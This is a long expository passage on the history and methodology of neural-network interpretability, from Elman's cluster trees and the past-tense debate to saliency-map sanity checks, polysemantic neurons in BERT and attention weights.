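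A footnote to the paper contains the best contemporary objection to it. Tony Plate had pointed out to Elman that the hidden activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and that words of the same class tend to follow the same words. The average activations for words of the same class would therefore be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman responded by clustering all the individual occurrences without averaging. Every occurrence fell into the branch of its own word, and the larger branches stayed the same. This shows that averaging did not create the tree, but we can't tell whether learning did, because Elman used the trained network for both analyses.

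Elman also replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran 10,000 new sentences through the network without further training. In the resulting tree, "zog" took the place of "man". He compared this to a listener guessing the meaning of an unfamiliar word. But the connections from zog's input unit still had their arbitrary starting weights, so only the influence Plate had described, that of the preceding words, could have put "zog" among the humans.

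Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated Elman's study and got a worse tree, which separated nouns and verbs poorly. They suggested that grouping the hidden patterns by the current word might not be the best measure, and grouping them by the word to be predicted produced much cleaner classes. They then clustered the words without the network, using only counts of how often each of the other words came next. The result closely resembled the network's tree based on the current word. This is compatible with Elman's account, in which the network had to learn word classes from such statistics. But it means that the tree describes the sentences at least as much as the network, and that finding nouns and verbs in it reveals little about how the network makes its predictions.

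Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained a simple recurrent network on strings of letters from a small artificial grammar and found that its hidden patterns formed clusters matching the grammar's internal states. In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (1994), Kolen fed strings from the same grammar to untrained networks with random weights and found clusters there as well.

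A network with a single hidden unit shows why. Suppose the letter *a* halves the unit's activation, and *b* halves it and then adds 0.5. Whatever came earlier, the activation ends up between 0 and 0.5 after an *a* and between 0.5 and 1 after a *b*. The letter before that determines which half of the range it falls in. For example, it is between 0 and 0.25 after *aa* and between 0.25 and 0.5 after *ba*. Each step squeezes the whole space into a smaller region, so states with the same recent letters end up close together. In the artificial grammar, the last two letters determine the grammar's state, so clustering by recent letters also clusters by grammatical state.

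Kolen concluded that the most cited discovery of recurrent network training was "a property independent of its training". He made a strong case for the artificial grammar, and noted that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had themselves published a diagram of clusters from before training. But he did not repeat the test with Elman's sentences. Elman's tree groups different words, such as "cat" and "mouse", whose separate input units push a random network in unrelated directions. Some of that tree therefore probably came from learning, but we can't tell how much without a tree made the same way from an untrained network.

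### Following a sentence through the hidden layer

A cluster tree shows which states are close together, but it shows the space only indirectly and leaves out how one state leads to the next. For sentences with relative clauses, *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) used principal component analysis instead. This method finds the direction along which a set of activation vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. Such a direction can pick up something that no single unit represents.

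The network had 70 hidden units and a vocabulary of 23 items, including the full stop. It failed when Elman trained it on the full mixture of sentences from the start, so he trained it in four phases of 10,000 sentences, with five passes through each. The share of sentences with relative clauses rose from zero in the first phase to 25%, 50% and 75% in the later ones. On new sentences from the same grammar, the average cosine between the network's predictions and the true probabilities was 0.852. For instance, it predicted a verb after "boys who Mary chases". In a simple sentence, "chases" needs an object after it, but here the object, "boys", has already appeared.

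Elman then tracked the hidden layer's activity word by word. The second principal component seemed to encode whether the main subject was singular or plural. He compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had occurred in training. The paths for the two sentences separated along this component at the first noun, stayed apart through the identical words "who boys chase", and came together after the main verb, when the subject's number no longer mattered. Other components seemed to distinguish subjects from objects and the three types of verb. In a plot of the first component against the eleventh, a relative clause traced the same shape as the main clause but slightly displaced, and a clause nested inside it was displaced again. The pattern degraded after about three levels of embedding.

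The evidence for the second component is stronger than a cluster tree can provide, because the label implies when the difference should appear and disappear, and the difference did so in new sentences. The evidence from the relative-clause plot is weaker. Seventy components can form 2,415 pairs, and Elman did not explain how he chose the first and the eleventh, so a reader cannot judge how many other plots would have looked as orderly. He found the same pattern in all sentences of that form, which helps, but he also noticed that the network kept successive clauses distinct when the task did not require it. The hidden layer evidently contained information that did not affect the predictions.

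Someone could test the label "number of the main subject" by shifting the activation vector along the second component, from its singular to its plural position, partway through "boy who boys chase". If the label is right, the predicted verb should change from "chases" to "chase". Elman did not report such a test, although similar tools existed. His list of promising methods included skeletonization, which Mozer and Smolensky had introduced to estimate how much worse a network would perform without each of its units.

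He was cautious about the general conclusion, warning that principal components are linear and may give an incomplete picture of a nonlinear computation. He also criticised the habit of saying that networks such as NETtalk had learned "implicit rules" when people meant only that the networks' behaviour was complicated. He called the phrase "a description of our own failure to understand the mechanism".

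### Storing who did what to whom

The methods so far look for structure in a trained network. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) instead started with symbolic structures and worked out how activation vectors could represent them. He began this work as a reply to critics who said that networks could not represent structured thoughts.

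If a network represents "John hit Mary" by adding a vector for John to a vector for Mary, it gets the same total for "Mary hit John". One remedy is to reserve a separate group of units for each role, as NETtalk does for each of its seven letter positions. Smolensky instead gave each role its own vector and multiplied every element of it by every element of the vector for the role's filler, such as John. The resulting table of products is the tensor product of the two vectors, and adding the tables for all the roles gives the representation of the whole sentence.

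Let John be (3, 1) and Mary (1, 2), and let the agent role be (0.6, 0.8) and the patient role (0.8, −0.6). Each product needs four units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as agent | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Mary as patient | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 × −0.6 = −0.6 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 2 × −0.6 = −1.2 |
| Sum: "John hit Mary" | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.4 |

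"Mary hit John" gives a different sum: 3, −1, 2 and 1.

Weighting the units by the agent vector and adding them in pairs recovers the agent. Units 1 and 2 give 2.6 × 0.6 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 3, and units 3 and 4 give 2.2 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 1. The result, (3, 1), is John's vector. Mary's vector contributes nothing because the two role vectors are at right angles (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0), and John's vector keeps its original size because the agent vector has length 1.

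If the patient role is instead (1, 0), which is not at right angles to the agent role, the four units hold 2.8, 2.4, 2.6 and 0.8, and the same readout gives (3.6, 2.2). This is John plus 0.6 times Mary, where 0.6 is the overlap between the two roles. Weighting by (0, 1.25) still recovers John exactly as (3, 1), because that vector has an overlap of 0 with the patient role and 1 with the agent role. Such a readout vector exists for each role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. In two dimensions, that allows only two roles. With a third, some overlap is unavoidable, and no set of readouts can recover all three fillers exactly for every choice of fillers. Smolensky described this as graceful saturation, meaning that recovery is perfect below the network's capacity and gets gradually worse beyond it.

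The labels in this scheme cannot be wrong, because the designer chose them. The mathematics does not show whether any trained network stores sentences this way. Someone could test that by estimating role and filler vectors from some sentences and using them to predict the activations for others. Smolensky argued that even if networks one day learned to represent language by themselves, somebody would still have to explain how they did it, and that merely watching networks had already proved "woefully inadequate" for much simpler tasks.

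### What "distributed" means

By this time researchers were using "distributed" to mean several things. In 1991 the philosopher Tim van Gelder surveyed these uses and argued that the most important idea was superposition. In his view, a representation is distributed in the full sense if it represents several items and uses the same resources for each, so that no part belongs to one item rather than another. Spreading an item over many units is not enough to meet this definition.

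This definition distinguishes between networks of the period in a way the looser usage does not. In the tensor example, the two items are superposed because all four units carry both "John as agent" and "Mary as patient". The family-tree network is a mixed case. Its weights store many facts together, with each weight contributing to many of them. But within the pattern for a person, nationality and generation each have a unit largely to themselves, which is why Hinton could label those units by eye. NETtalk's hidden layer is in between, with a few vowel units among many units that are hard to label.

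The modern sense of the word requires a layer to hold more items than it has dimensions, but van Gelder's does not. In the tensor example, two items share four units, and a reader can still recover each item exactly. But unit 1, with a value of 2.6, stands for neither John nor Mary, and the same is true of the other three. Someone who examined the units one at a time, as Hinton did with the family trees network, would find none they could label.

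## Why did critics say these were not explanations, and who turned out to be right?

Researchers used clustering and component analysis to find out what a network had learned. The connectionists' critics mostly asked instead whether a network that had learned a task explained how people do it. They argued that networks mishandled language and did not explain why human thought is orderly, and that even a network that matched human behaviour perfectly would not be a theory. Many of their predictions about what networks could never do have since failed. Their complaint about explanation has held up better, and it applies to explanations of networks as well as of the mind.

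### A network that learned the past tense

Children learning English often say "came" and "went" at first, then "comed" and "goed", and later the correct forms again. They also add the regular ending to invented verbs, saying "ricked" after an experimenter teaches them "rick". Many psychologists took this as strong evidence that children learn a rule, apply it too widely, and then master the exceptions. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, tried to reproduce the sequence with a network that contained no rule. They compared rule-like behavior to the regular shape of a honeycomb, which results from balls of wax pressing on each other.

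The network takes a verb's base form as input and produces its past tense as output. It has 460 input units, each connected to all 460 output units, which makes 211,600 weights. It has no hidden layer, and it learns by Rosenblatt's error-correcting procedure.

Since verbs vary in length, Rumelhart and McClelland broke each one into overlapping triples of sounds, called Wickelphones after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren. The Wickelphones in "came" are start-*k*-*a*, *k*-*a*-*m* and *a*-*m*-end. A unit for every possible triple would have required about two billion connections, so each unit instead stands for a triple of sound properties, such as a vowel between two interrupted consonants. Each Wickelphone turns on 16 units. Rumelhart and McClelland also turned on most of the units for similar triples, so that learning about one verb would affect others that sound like it.

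They used a miniature network to show how one set of weights can hold both a rule and an exception. The network has eight input and eight output units. Each input pattern turns on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the first two and switch the last, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The only exception is 1-4-7, which stays the same.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the miniature network on just these two patterns, 20 times each. It got each output unit right nearly 90% of the time, and nothing in its training marked either pattern as the exception. Then they trained it on all 18 patterns. After ten passes it wrongly applied the rule to 1-4-7, because 17 of every 18 examples pushed the weights that way. Once errors on the regular patterns were rare, most of the remaining corrections were for the exception, and these strengthened the connections from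 units 1 and 4 to unit 7. After 500 passes the network got nearly everything right.

The full network went through the same stages. Rumelhart and McClelland trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten passes. They then added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it for another 190 passes. For the common irregular verbs, forms like "gived" were stronger than the correct ones from about the 11th pass to the 30th, after which the correct forms became stronger. By the end, the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

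The final test used 86 rarer verbs that the network had never processed, including 72 regular ones. For 48 of the 72, the correct form was the only response strong enough to count. For another 12, the correct form appeared alongside a wrong one, and for six the network gave no clear response. It also produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling". Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child need not work out "what the rules are, nor even that there are rules".

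### What produced the success?

In *On Language and Connectionism* (Pinker and Prince, 1988), the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince called the network a tour de force but criticized it in detail. They scored the same test more strictly, giving no credit for a correct form that came with a wrong one, and counted failures on 24 of the 72 regular verbs. The network's mistakes included "membled" for "mailed" and "toureder" for "toured". Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that young children are unreliable too, giving the regular form of invented verbs only 51% of the time in a 1958 study. Pinker and Prince replied that children grow into adults, and every adult can form the past tense of "soak".

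Much of their criticism concerned the encoding, which the designers had chosen and the network had not learned. The Australian language Oykangand has the words *albal* ("straight") and *albalbal* ("ramrod straight"), which break into the same set of triples, so the network could not distinguish them. "Slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, although they sound alike. "Ring" and "wring" have the same code, so the network must give both the same past tense, although "ring" should become "rang" and "wring" should become "wrung".

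Some of the network's success also came from the encoding. English speakers know that a verb "to Bach" would take a *t* sound in the past tense, as "pass" does, because both final sounds are voiceless. They know this even though no ordinary English word ends in the German *ch*. A network with a separate unit for each sound would have no basis for treating the two alike. Rumelhart and McClelland had deliberately chosen sound properties that would make such generalisations easy, and those properties came from linguistics.

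Pinker and Prince traced the temporary errors to the order of training. The share of regular verbs jumped from 20% to 80% when 410 verbs were added to the first ten, and errors such as "gived" appeared immediately afterwards. Rumelhart and McClelland had defended this schedule by arguing that children's vocabularies grow suddenly and that the most common verbs tend to be irregular. Pinker and Prince checked records of four children's speech and found that about half of the verbs were regular at every stage, with no jump before the errors began. They suspected that more practice on the first ten verbs might have prevented the errors, but they did not rerun the simulation to test this.

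Pinker and Prince also had a good test of the blending explanation for errors like "ated", which the network produces by combining "ate" and "eated". They argued that children instead mistake "ate" for the base verb and add "-ed" to it. Children also say "wenting", which a blend of past-tense forms cannot produce. When the psychologist Stan Kuczaj gave children the base form in a sentence about the future and asked them to put it in the past, errors like "ated" almost vanished. The network always received the base form, yet its blends still grew stronger relative to forms like "eated" as training continued.

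Pinker and Prince's most general argument came from a sketch of a rival system that learns by proposing rules. It strengthens a rule each time a verb fits it, and the rules compete to form the past tense. Such a system can also produce "speaked" for a while after getting "spoke" right, as children do. The network's match with children therefore did not favour networks over rules, since both accounts included frequency and competition. But Pinker and Prince worked through only a few verbs by hand, so the sketch shows what a rule system could do and is not evidence that children have one.

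Pinker and Prince went too far in blaming many of the failures on "central features of connectionist ideology" and saying these could be repaired only by copying symbolic theories. The network they had examined had no hidden layer and an unusual way of encoding words. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) showed that encoder-decoder networks, which read a word symbol by symbol and then write another, avoid most of the 1988 criticisms. This result does not answer their objection to the 1986 account of why children say "comed", which relied on a change in vocabulary that Pinker and Prince could not find.

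The question of how children do it remained open after both papers. By 2002, connectionists and defenders of rules were interpreting the same evidence in opposite ways, and they disagreed even about whether children acquire the regular ending suddenly or gradually. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) judged the original chapter enormously successful at stimulating research.

### Systematic thought

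Also in 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published an argument that did not depend on how well any network performed. They pointed out that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", and called this property systematicity. A system of symbols has it by default, because it builds both sentences from the same parts. But one could train a network to handle one sentence and not the other, so saying that the mind is a network does not explain why no one understands only one of them.

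Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionist networks could explain systematicity only if they represented John, Mary and seeing as separate parts. But they argued that such networks would merely show how a brain might run a symbolic program, much as a circuit diagram shows how a computer runs software, and that the psychological explanation would be in the program.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the argument with a language of four sentences, which combine two names and one relation in every possible way. A speaker with a list of the four could use the language perfectly. But if every speaker had all four sentences and nobody had just three, the list would not explain why. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, and asked what would make it do so.

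The argument depends heavily on the words "by default", because someone could write a symbolic grammar in which "John" may only be a subject. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge this, but reply that such a grammar needs an extra restriction, whereas a network can be unsystematic without one. A connectionist can answer that training makes the network systematic, since people hear most names as both subjects and objects, but this requires evidence that training reliably has that effect.

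Smolensky instead agreed that systematicity needed explaining and offered his tensor products as the explanation. A network that can store "John hit Mary" as a tensor product can store "Mary hit John" using the same vectors for the names and roles. In 1990 Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected that John's vector is not separately present in the sum that represents the sentence, so it cannot have effects the way a symbol in a computer can. This seems too strong, because fixed weights can recover the vector and later units can use the result. A better objection is that Smolensky designed the scheme, and nothing about networks in general makes them adopt it. By the mid-1990s Smolensky held that the network level gives the causes of behaviour and the symbolic level explains it, which conceded part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument.

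Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed in 2023 that the right training was enough. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on miniature languages whose words stand for coloured discs or operations on them. In one language, "fep" might mean a red disc and "blicket" might mean "repeat three times", so "fep blicket" would mean three red discs. Each question came with a few examples from its language, and the network had to interpret a new combination that included a colour word it had seen only on its own.

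Goodale and Mascarenhas retested this network on 100 new strings, trying each one with every assignment of words to colours. It was always right on 51 strings, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one string it scored 62% when the colour it had seen only by itself was green and 16% when that colour was yellow. It could learn a word meaning "repeat *n* times" for any *n* from 2 to 8, the range used in training, but not for 1 or 9. They also trained new networks without any rules of length 4, and these could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, even though their training included lengths 3 and 5.

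These results refute the claim that Lake and Baroni's network is systematic. They are weaker evidence about networks in general, because this one was trained on a single narrow task. Goodale and Mascarenhas also cite GPT-4's score of 58% on the task, but that figure dates from 2023. They expect people would do better on the new strings but did not test any people. On their reading of Fodor and Pylyshyn, even a perfect score would not have answered the main question of why the network was systematic.

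### When is a working network a theory?

McCloskey argued in *Networks and Theories* that a network is not a theory until someone knows what produced its fit to human data. His objection applies even to a network that makes no mistakes, because the fit could come from the encoding, the number of units, the learning procedure or the training examples, and a good fit does not reveal which. Pinker and Prince had made the same complaint about the past-tense network, writing that it was "not obvious what features of the model give it its empirical successes".

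The psychologist Mark Seidenberg replied in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993) that connectionism offers a small set of general principles that apply in many areas. In his view, a theory explains a finding if it derives it from such principles, but only describes the finding if it was built around it. His main example was a network he had developed with McClelland for reading words aloud. It used a single mechanism for regular, irregular and made-up words, and it connected the effects of a word's frequency and of how consistently its spelling matches its sound, which researchers had treated separately. Seidenberg's reply gives a good account of what a connectionist theory could look like, but it does not answer McCloskey unless someone shows that the general principles, and not some detail of the network, produced the result.

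In 1998 the psychologist Christopher Green reopened the dispute. He treated every unit and connection as a theoretical entity, and complained that there were hundreds of them, that most were optional, and that none corresponded to anything in the theory of the mind. He thought the only solution was to restrict networks to what is known about real neurons and offer them as models of the brain. This would not have solved the problem, because even with a perfect copy of a brain, we would still have to work out which of its properties mattered.

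Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, answered that theories "are put forward by scientists, not by models". He argued that the theory is in the article describing the network, and that its terms are general properties of networks rather than individual units. His best example concerned deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage. Patients misread a word as one that looks similar, such as "cot" for "cat", or as one with a related meaning, such as "dog" for "cat". Geoffrey Hinton and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice had built a network that made both kinds of error when they damaged it.

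David Plaut and Shallice then varied the network's task, its layers and connections, its training procedure and the way they tested it. The mixture of errors persisted through nearly all these changes. In all the versions, each word's meaning acted as an attractor, a pattern of activity that the network settles into from any similar pattern. Comparing versions meets McCloskey's demand much better than a good fit does, because it separates the properties that matter from those that happened to be present. It also required building many networks, while most researchers built only one.

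In *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science* (2001), Green imagined a historian who trains a network on the conditions before past uprisings until it correctly gives the outcome of each. The network would "predict" the French Revolution, but no one would learn from it why revolutions happen. Infinitely many theories fit any finite set of data, so a correct output cannot show that the network reached it as people do. Green had the same difficulty with his own network. He trained it on 80% of the standard transformations of propositional logic and it got the other 20% right, but he could not describe its hidden units in logical terms. His argument succeeds against anyone who treats a network's fit to the data as an explanation, but it does not show that the hidden units cannot be explained. Goldsmith could already list a dozen works that had examined how networks work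 inside.

### Turning networks into rules

Some computer scientists tried to explain networks by converting them into rules that a person could read. One approach was to search each unit's weights for combinations of inputs that would turn the unit on. The number of possible combinations doubles with each additional input, so an output unit with 460 inputs, like those in the past-tense network, would have 2⁴⁶⁰ possible combinations.

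TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996, avoids the weights altogether. It treats the trained network as an oracle that will classify any input, and builds a decision tree that imitates its answers. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in a classification. TREPAN works as follows:

1. It asks the network to classify the training examples and uses those answers in place of the correct ones.
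2. It picks the branch of the tree where a further question could most improve agreement with the network.
3. If too few examples reach that branch, it generates new ones that satisfy all the earlier questions on the path, and asks the network to classify them.
4. It adds the question that best separates the network's classes, and returns to step 2 until the tree reaches a size limit or further questions have little to separate.

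The questions can take the form "are at least *m* of these *n* conditions true?", which keeps the tree small. Expressing "at least five of these ten symptoms" as ordinary rules would take 252 rules, one for each set of five symptoms.

Craven and Shavlik measured the tree's fidelity, which is the share of test cases where the tree and the network give the same answer. Unlike accuracy, fidelity measures how well the tree describes the network. If there are two classes and both the network and the tree are right on 90 of 100 cases, fidelity can be anywhere from 80% (if they are wrong on different cases) to 100% (if they are wrong on the same ones).

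A tree can have high fidelity and still explain very little. The 1986 symmetry network outputs "not symmetrical" for 56 of its 64 possible inputs. A tree that always gives that output, without testing the input at all, has a fidelity of 87.5% and contains no information about symmetry. Even perfect fidelity would establish only that the tree and the network give the same outputs, which is the problem Green raised. Comparing outputs cannot show whether the network makes the same distinctions as the tree, though ablation could test this.

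The symmetry task also shows how a tree can become unreadable even when the network's own procedure is simple. If a tree tests one input at a time, every symmetrical pattern needs its own branch, because changing any single input would change the answer. Six inputs require eight such branches, and twenty require 1,024. A network needs only two hidden units in either case. Rule extraction declined as the lists of rules grew too long to read. The inputs had also changed. A doctor can understand a rule about a patient's age or blood pressure, but a rule about the brightness of one pixel in a photograph means nothing by itself.

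### What later networks settled

As late as 2002, the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that the successes of connectionism were limited, and that there were "principled reasons" why connectionist networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. *The New Associationism* quotes this passage and notes that networks now beat people at chess and Go, solve Mathematical Olympiad problems and write poetry. It concludes that the opponents of connectionism "seemed to have backed the wrong horse" about what networks can do. Fodor and Pylyshyn had dismissed connectionist learning as "a sort of statistical modeling", but statistical modelling turned out to be far more powerful than they expected.

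The connectionists of 1986 deserve only part of the credit. *The New Associationism* points out that the networks that succeeded were many-layered ones trained with backpropagation, usually in specialised designs such as the transformer. The past-tense network had a single layer of adjustable weights, and a larger version would still have confused "ring" with "wring".

*The New Associationism* also tries to identify the property that produced the success, which is the kind of answer McCloskey asked for. It proposes gradual correction of errors against a target, which it finds in language models, image generators and game-playing systems. It accepts that the designs of the networks matter too, and it leaves open how far human learning works the same way. So there is now a plausible general account of how networks come to perform well, but it does not show what any particular network has learned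 to do.

In 1988, Pinker and Prince set out three possibilities for a successful network. It might contain the familiar rules in another form. It might have no internal states that correspond to steps in a symbolic account, so that rules describe its behaviour only roughly. Or it might have parts that work like symbols but that no linguist would have thought of. A language model that never gets a past tense wrong could be any of the three. To decide between them, researchers must find the states that carry information about tense, change them, and check whether the verb changes as the explanation predicts.

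## What went wrong with heat maps, single neurons, attention weights and probes?

In 2012 a deep neural network won ImageNet, the main image-recognition contest, by a wide margin, and within a few years companies were relying on networks that nobody could explain. Hardly anyone offered these networks as theories of the mind, so most of the objections of the 1980s no longer applied. People wanted to know why a particular network had classified a photograph as a bird or a film review as negative. Until about 2021 they mostly looked at the pixels or words of the input, single neurons, the attention weights given to words, or whatever a probe could read from a layer. Each approach produced convincing pictures or scores, but the strongest claims made for it failed once someone ran a suitable comparison.

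### Heat maps from untrained networks

An image classifier gives each class a score. The simplest heat map shows, for each pixel *x*, the gradient ∂S/∂x, which is how fast the chosen class's score *S* would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation already calculates how a network's error changes with each weight, and extending the calculation to the pixels adds only one step, so making a map takes very little computation.

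Gradient maps look speckled, so researchers invented cleaner ones. "Gradient times input" multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients is similar, but averages the gradient over a series of images that fade in from a blank one. Guided backpropagation replaces negative values with zero as the gradient passes back through each layer. Grad-CAM goes back only as far as the last convolutional layer, where each unit covers a patch of the image, so its maps are blurry. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens each map by multiplying it by a guided backpropagation map.

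*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes heat maps of this kind as the dominant way of interpreting image networks at the time. Supporters hoped the maps would satisfy regulators, help engineers find faults and expose hidden biases. One medical group used guided backpropagation in a system for detecting shadows in ultrasound scans.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depended on anything the network had learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back towards the pixels. At each stage they redrew the heat map for the same photograph of a junco, a small bird. A network with random weights cannot recognise a junco, so a map that explains the recognition ought to change.

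The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized, but the guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the pattern of positive and negative values lost all relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird remained visible through many more stages. Anyone judging by eye would have thought that these maps still explained something.

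The outline remains because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is, and the map has the shape of the digit even if the gradient is pure noise.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its examples and does no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that if a map of a CT scan looked the same after training on random diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

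Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no training. Adebayo and colleagues showed how this can happen in a network with one convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter to every 3-by-3 patch and adds up the positive results. Each pixel belongs to nine patches, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights from the patches whose units are on. In an even area of the image, neighbouring pixels have the same units on and so the same gradient. At an edge, some units are on and others off, so the gradient differs and the edge stands out, even if the filter weights are random.

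*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's result depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation is therefore sensitive to training in some circumstances. But a photograph of one object on a plain background can't distinguish the methods, because a perfect explanation and an edge detector would both outline the object. People used guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs, where they couldn't tell what the network had contributed to the map. Passing the test also doesn't show that a map is correct, because for most real networks nobody knows what the correct map would be.

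Heat maps remain in use, and some researchers who develop them now run the randomisation test themselves. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which proposes an image classifier with built-in heat maps, randomises the network's layers one after another and reports that the maps change substantially.

### One neuron, several meanings

As doubts about heat maps grew, the researcher Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from them, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. He began by studying single neurons, an approach with a long history in neuroscience. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that responded to a bar or edge at one particular angle. They proposed that cells with more complicated preferences combine the signals of simpler ones. Taken to its extreme, this idea leads to the "grandmother cell"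 and a purely local representation.

Davies and Khakzar describe two ways researchers looked for such cells in artificial networks. The first is to run many images through the network and look at the ones that activate a neuron most strongly. The second is feature visualisation, which generates an image to activate the neuron. It starts from random noise, calculates how the neuron's activation would change with each pixel, adjusts the pixels slightly to increase the activation, and repeats the last two steps many times. Without constraints, this tends to produce patterns that look like static, so researchers add penalties that favour smoother images. The final image therefore depends partly on the penalties they choose.

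In a series of articles in 2020 and 2021, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI went further and tried to explain neurons "in terms of their weights". They studied circuits, which are groups of neurons and the weights between them. In an image network they found a neuron that responded to cars and traced its inputs to neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights made it respond more strongly to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. This is much better evidence than striking pictures, because the weights could have shown that the label was wrong. Hinton did something similar with his family trees in 1986, in a network with far fewer units.

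The same programme reported neurons that no single label fitted. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a serious obstacle, because a weight from that neuron could concern cats, cars or both. They suggested that the network was storing more features than it had neurons, an idea called superposition.

Neuroscientists had already met this problem in brains. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task. Many cells responded to mixtures of the things the monkeys had to track, a property called mixed selectivity. The researchers could still read each of these things from the whole population of cells, even after removing the part of each cell's response that was specific to it. They also argued that mixed responses are useful.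 The exclusive-or network, for example, depends on a hidden unit that comes on only when both inputs are on, which would confuse a researcher looking for a unit that represents either input alone.

The most thorough test of neuron labels was *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which studied the final layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and, for each of a random selection of neurons, looked at the ten sentences that activated it most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one Wikipedia collection described historical events and mostly began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described people taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Each collection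 alone suggested a clear label, but the three labels were unrelated.

The study compared neurons with random directions in activation space and with random sets of sentences, two comparisons that earlier work on neurons had usually left out. Annotators looked for patterns in the top ten sentences for each of 25 neurons and 33 random directions, and in 29 sets of ten sentences picked at random, without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. The patterns for the neurons were therefore real similarities between sentences, but a neuron was no more likely to have one than a random direction, which mixes all 768 neurons.

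Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are likely to be near each other and share a topic. The four collections also occupy separate regions, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its activations. A new collection therefore has different sentences furthest out in the neuron's direction, and the neuron gets a new label. Human imagination also contributed, as some annotators reported patterns far more often than others.

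Some of BERT's directions did have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily across the groups. In a single collection, chance alone would produce a steady trend in 1.7% of cases. Between 23% and 30% of the pairs of neurons and words had such a trend within one collection, but only 1.9% had it in all four. That is far more than chance would produce across four collections, but a small fraction of what a researcher with one collection would have found.

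Christian Szegedy and colleagues had already reported in 2013 that random mixtures of neurons in image networks seemed just as meaningful as single neurons. David Bau and colleagues disputed this in 2017. They tested neurons on a large set of images in which people had labelled objects, materials and colours, and found that far fewer random mixtures than single neurons matched a labelled concept. Single neurons therefore seem to be more meaningful than random mixtures in some image networks, but not in BERT's final layer.

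Neuron labels are still used, but as hypotheses that need further testing. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that many studies of neurons in language models did check their labels by intervening on the neurons. Davies and Khakzar point out a further difficulty, which is that the largest models have millions of neurons and there is no accepted method for deciding which ones are worth examining.

### Attention weights and two senses of "explanation"

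Attention was invented in 2014 for translation and soon became part of most networks that process language. In a simple text classifier, a recurrent network produces a hidden activation vector *h* for each word, which also depends on the surrounding words. The attention mechanism gives each vector a score and converts the scores into positive weights α that add up to 1. The classifier makes its decision from the weighted sum α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … . The weights look like a ready-made explanation because they set how much each word's vector counts in the sum. Papers highlighted the high-weight words in printed texts, and one from 2016 called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models".

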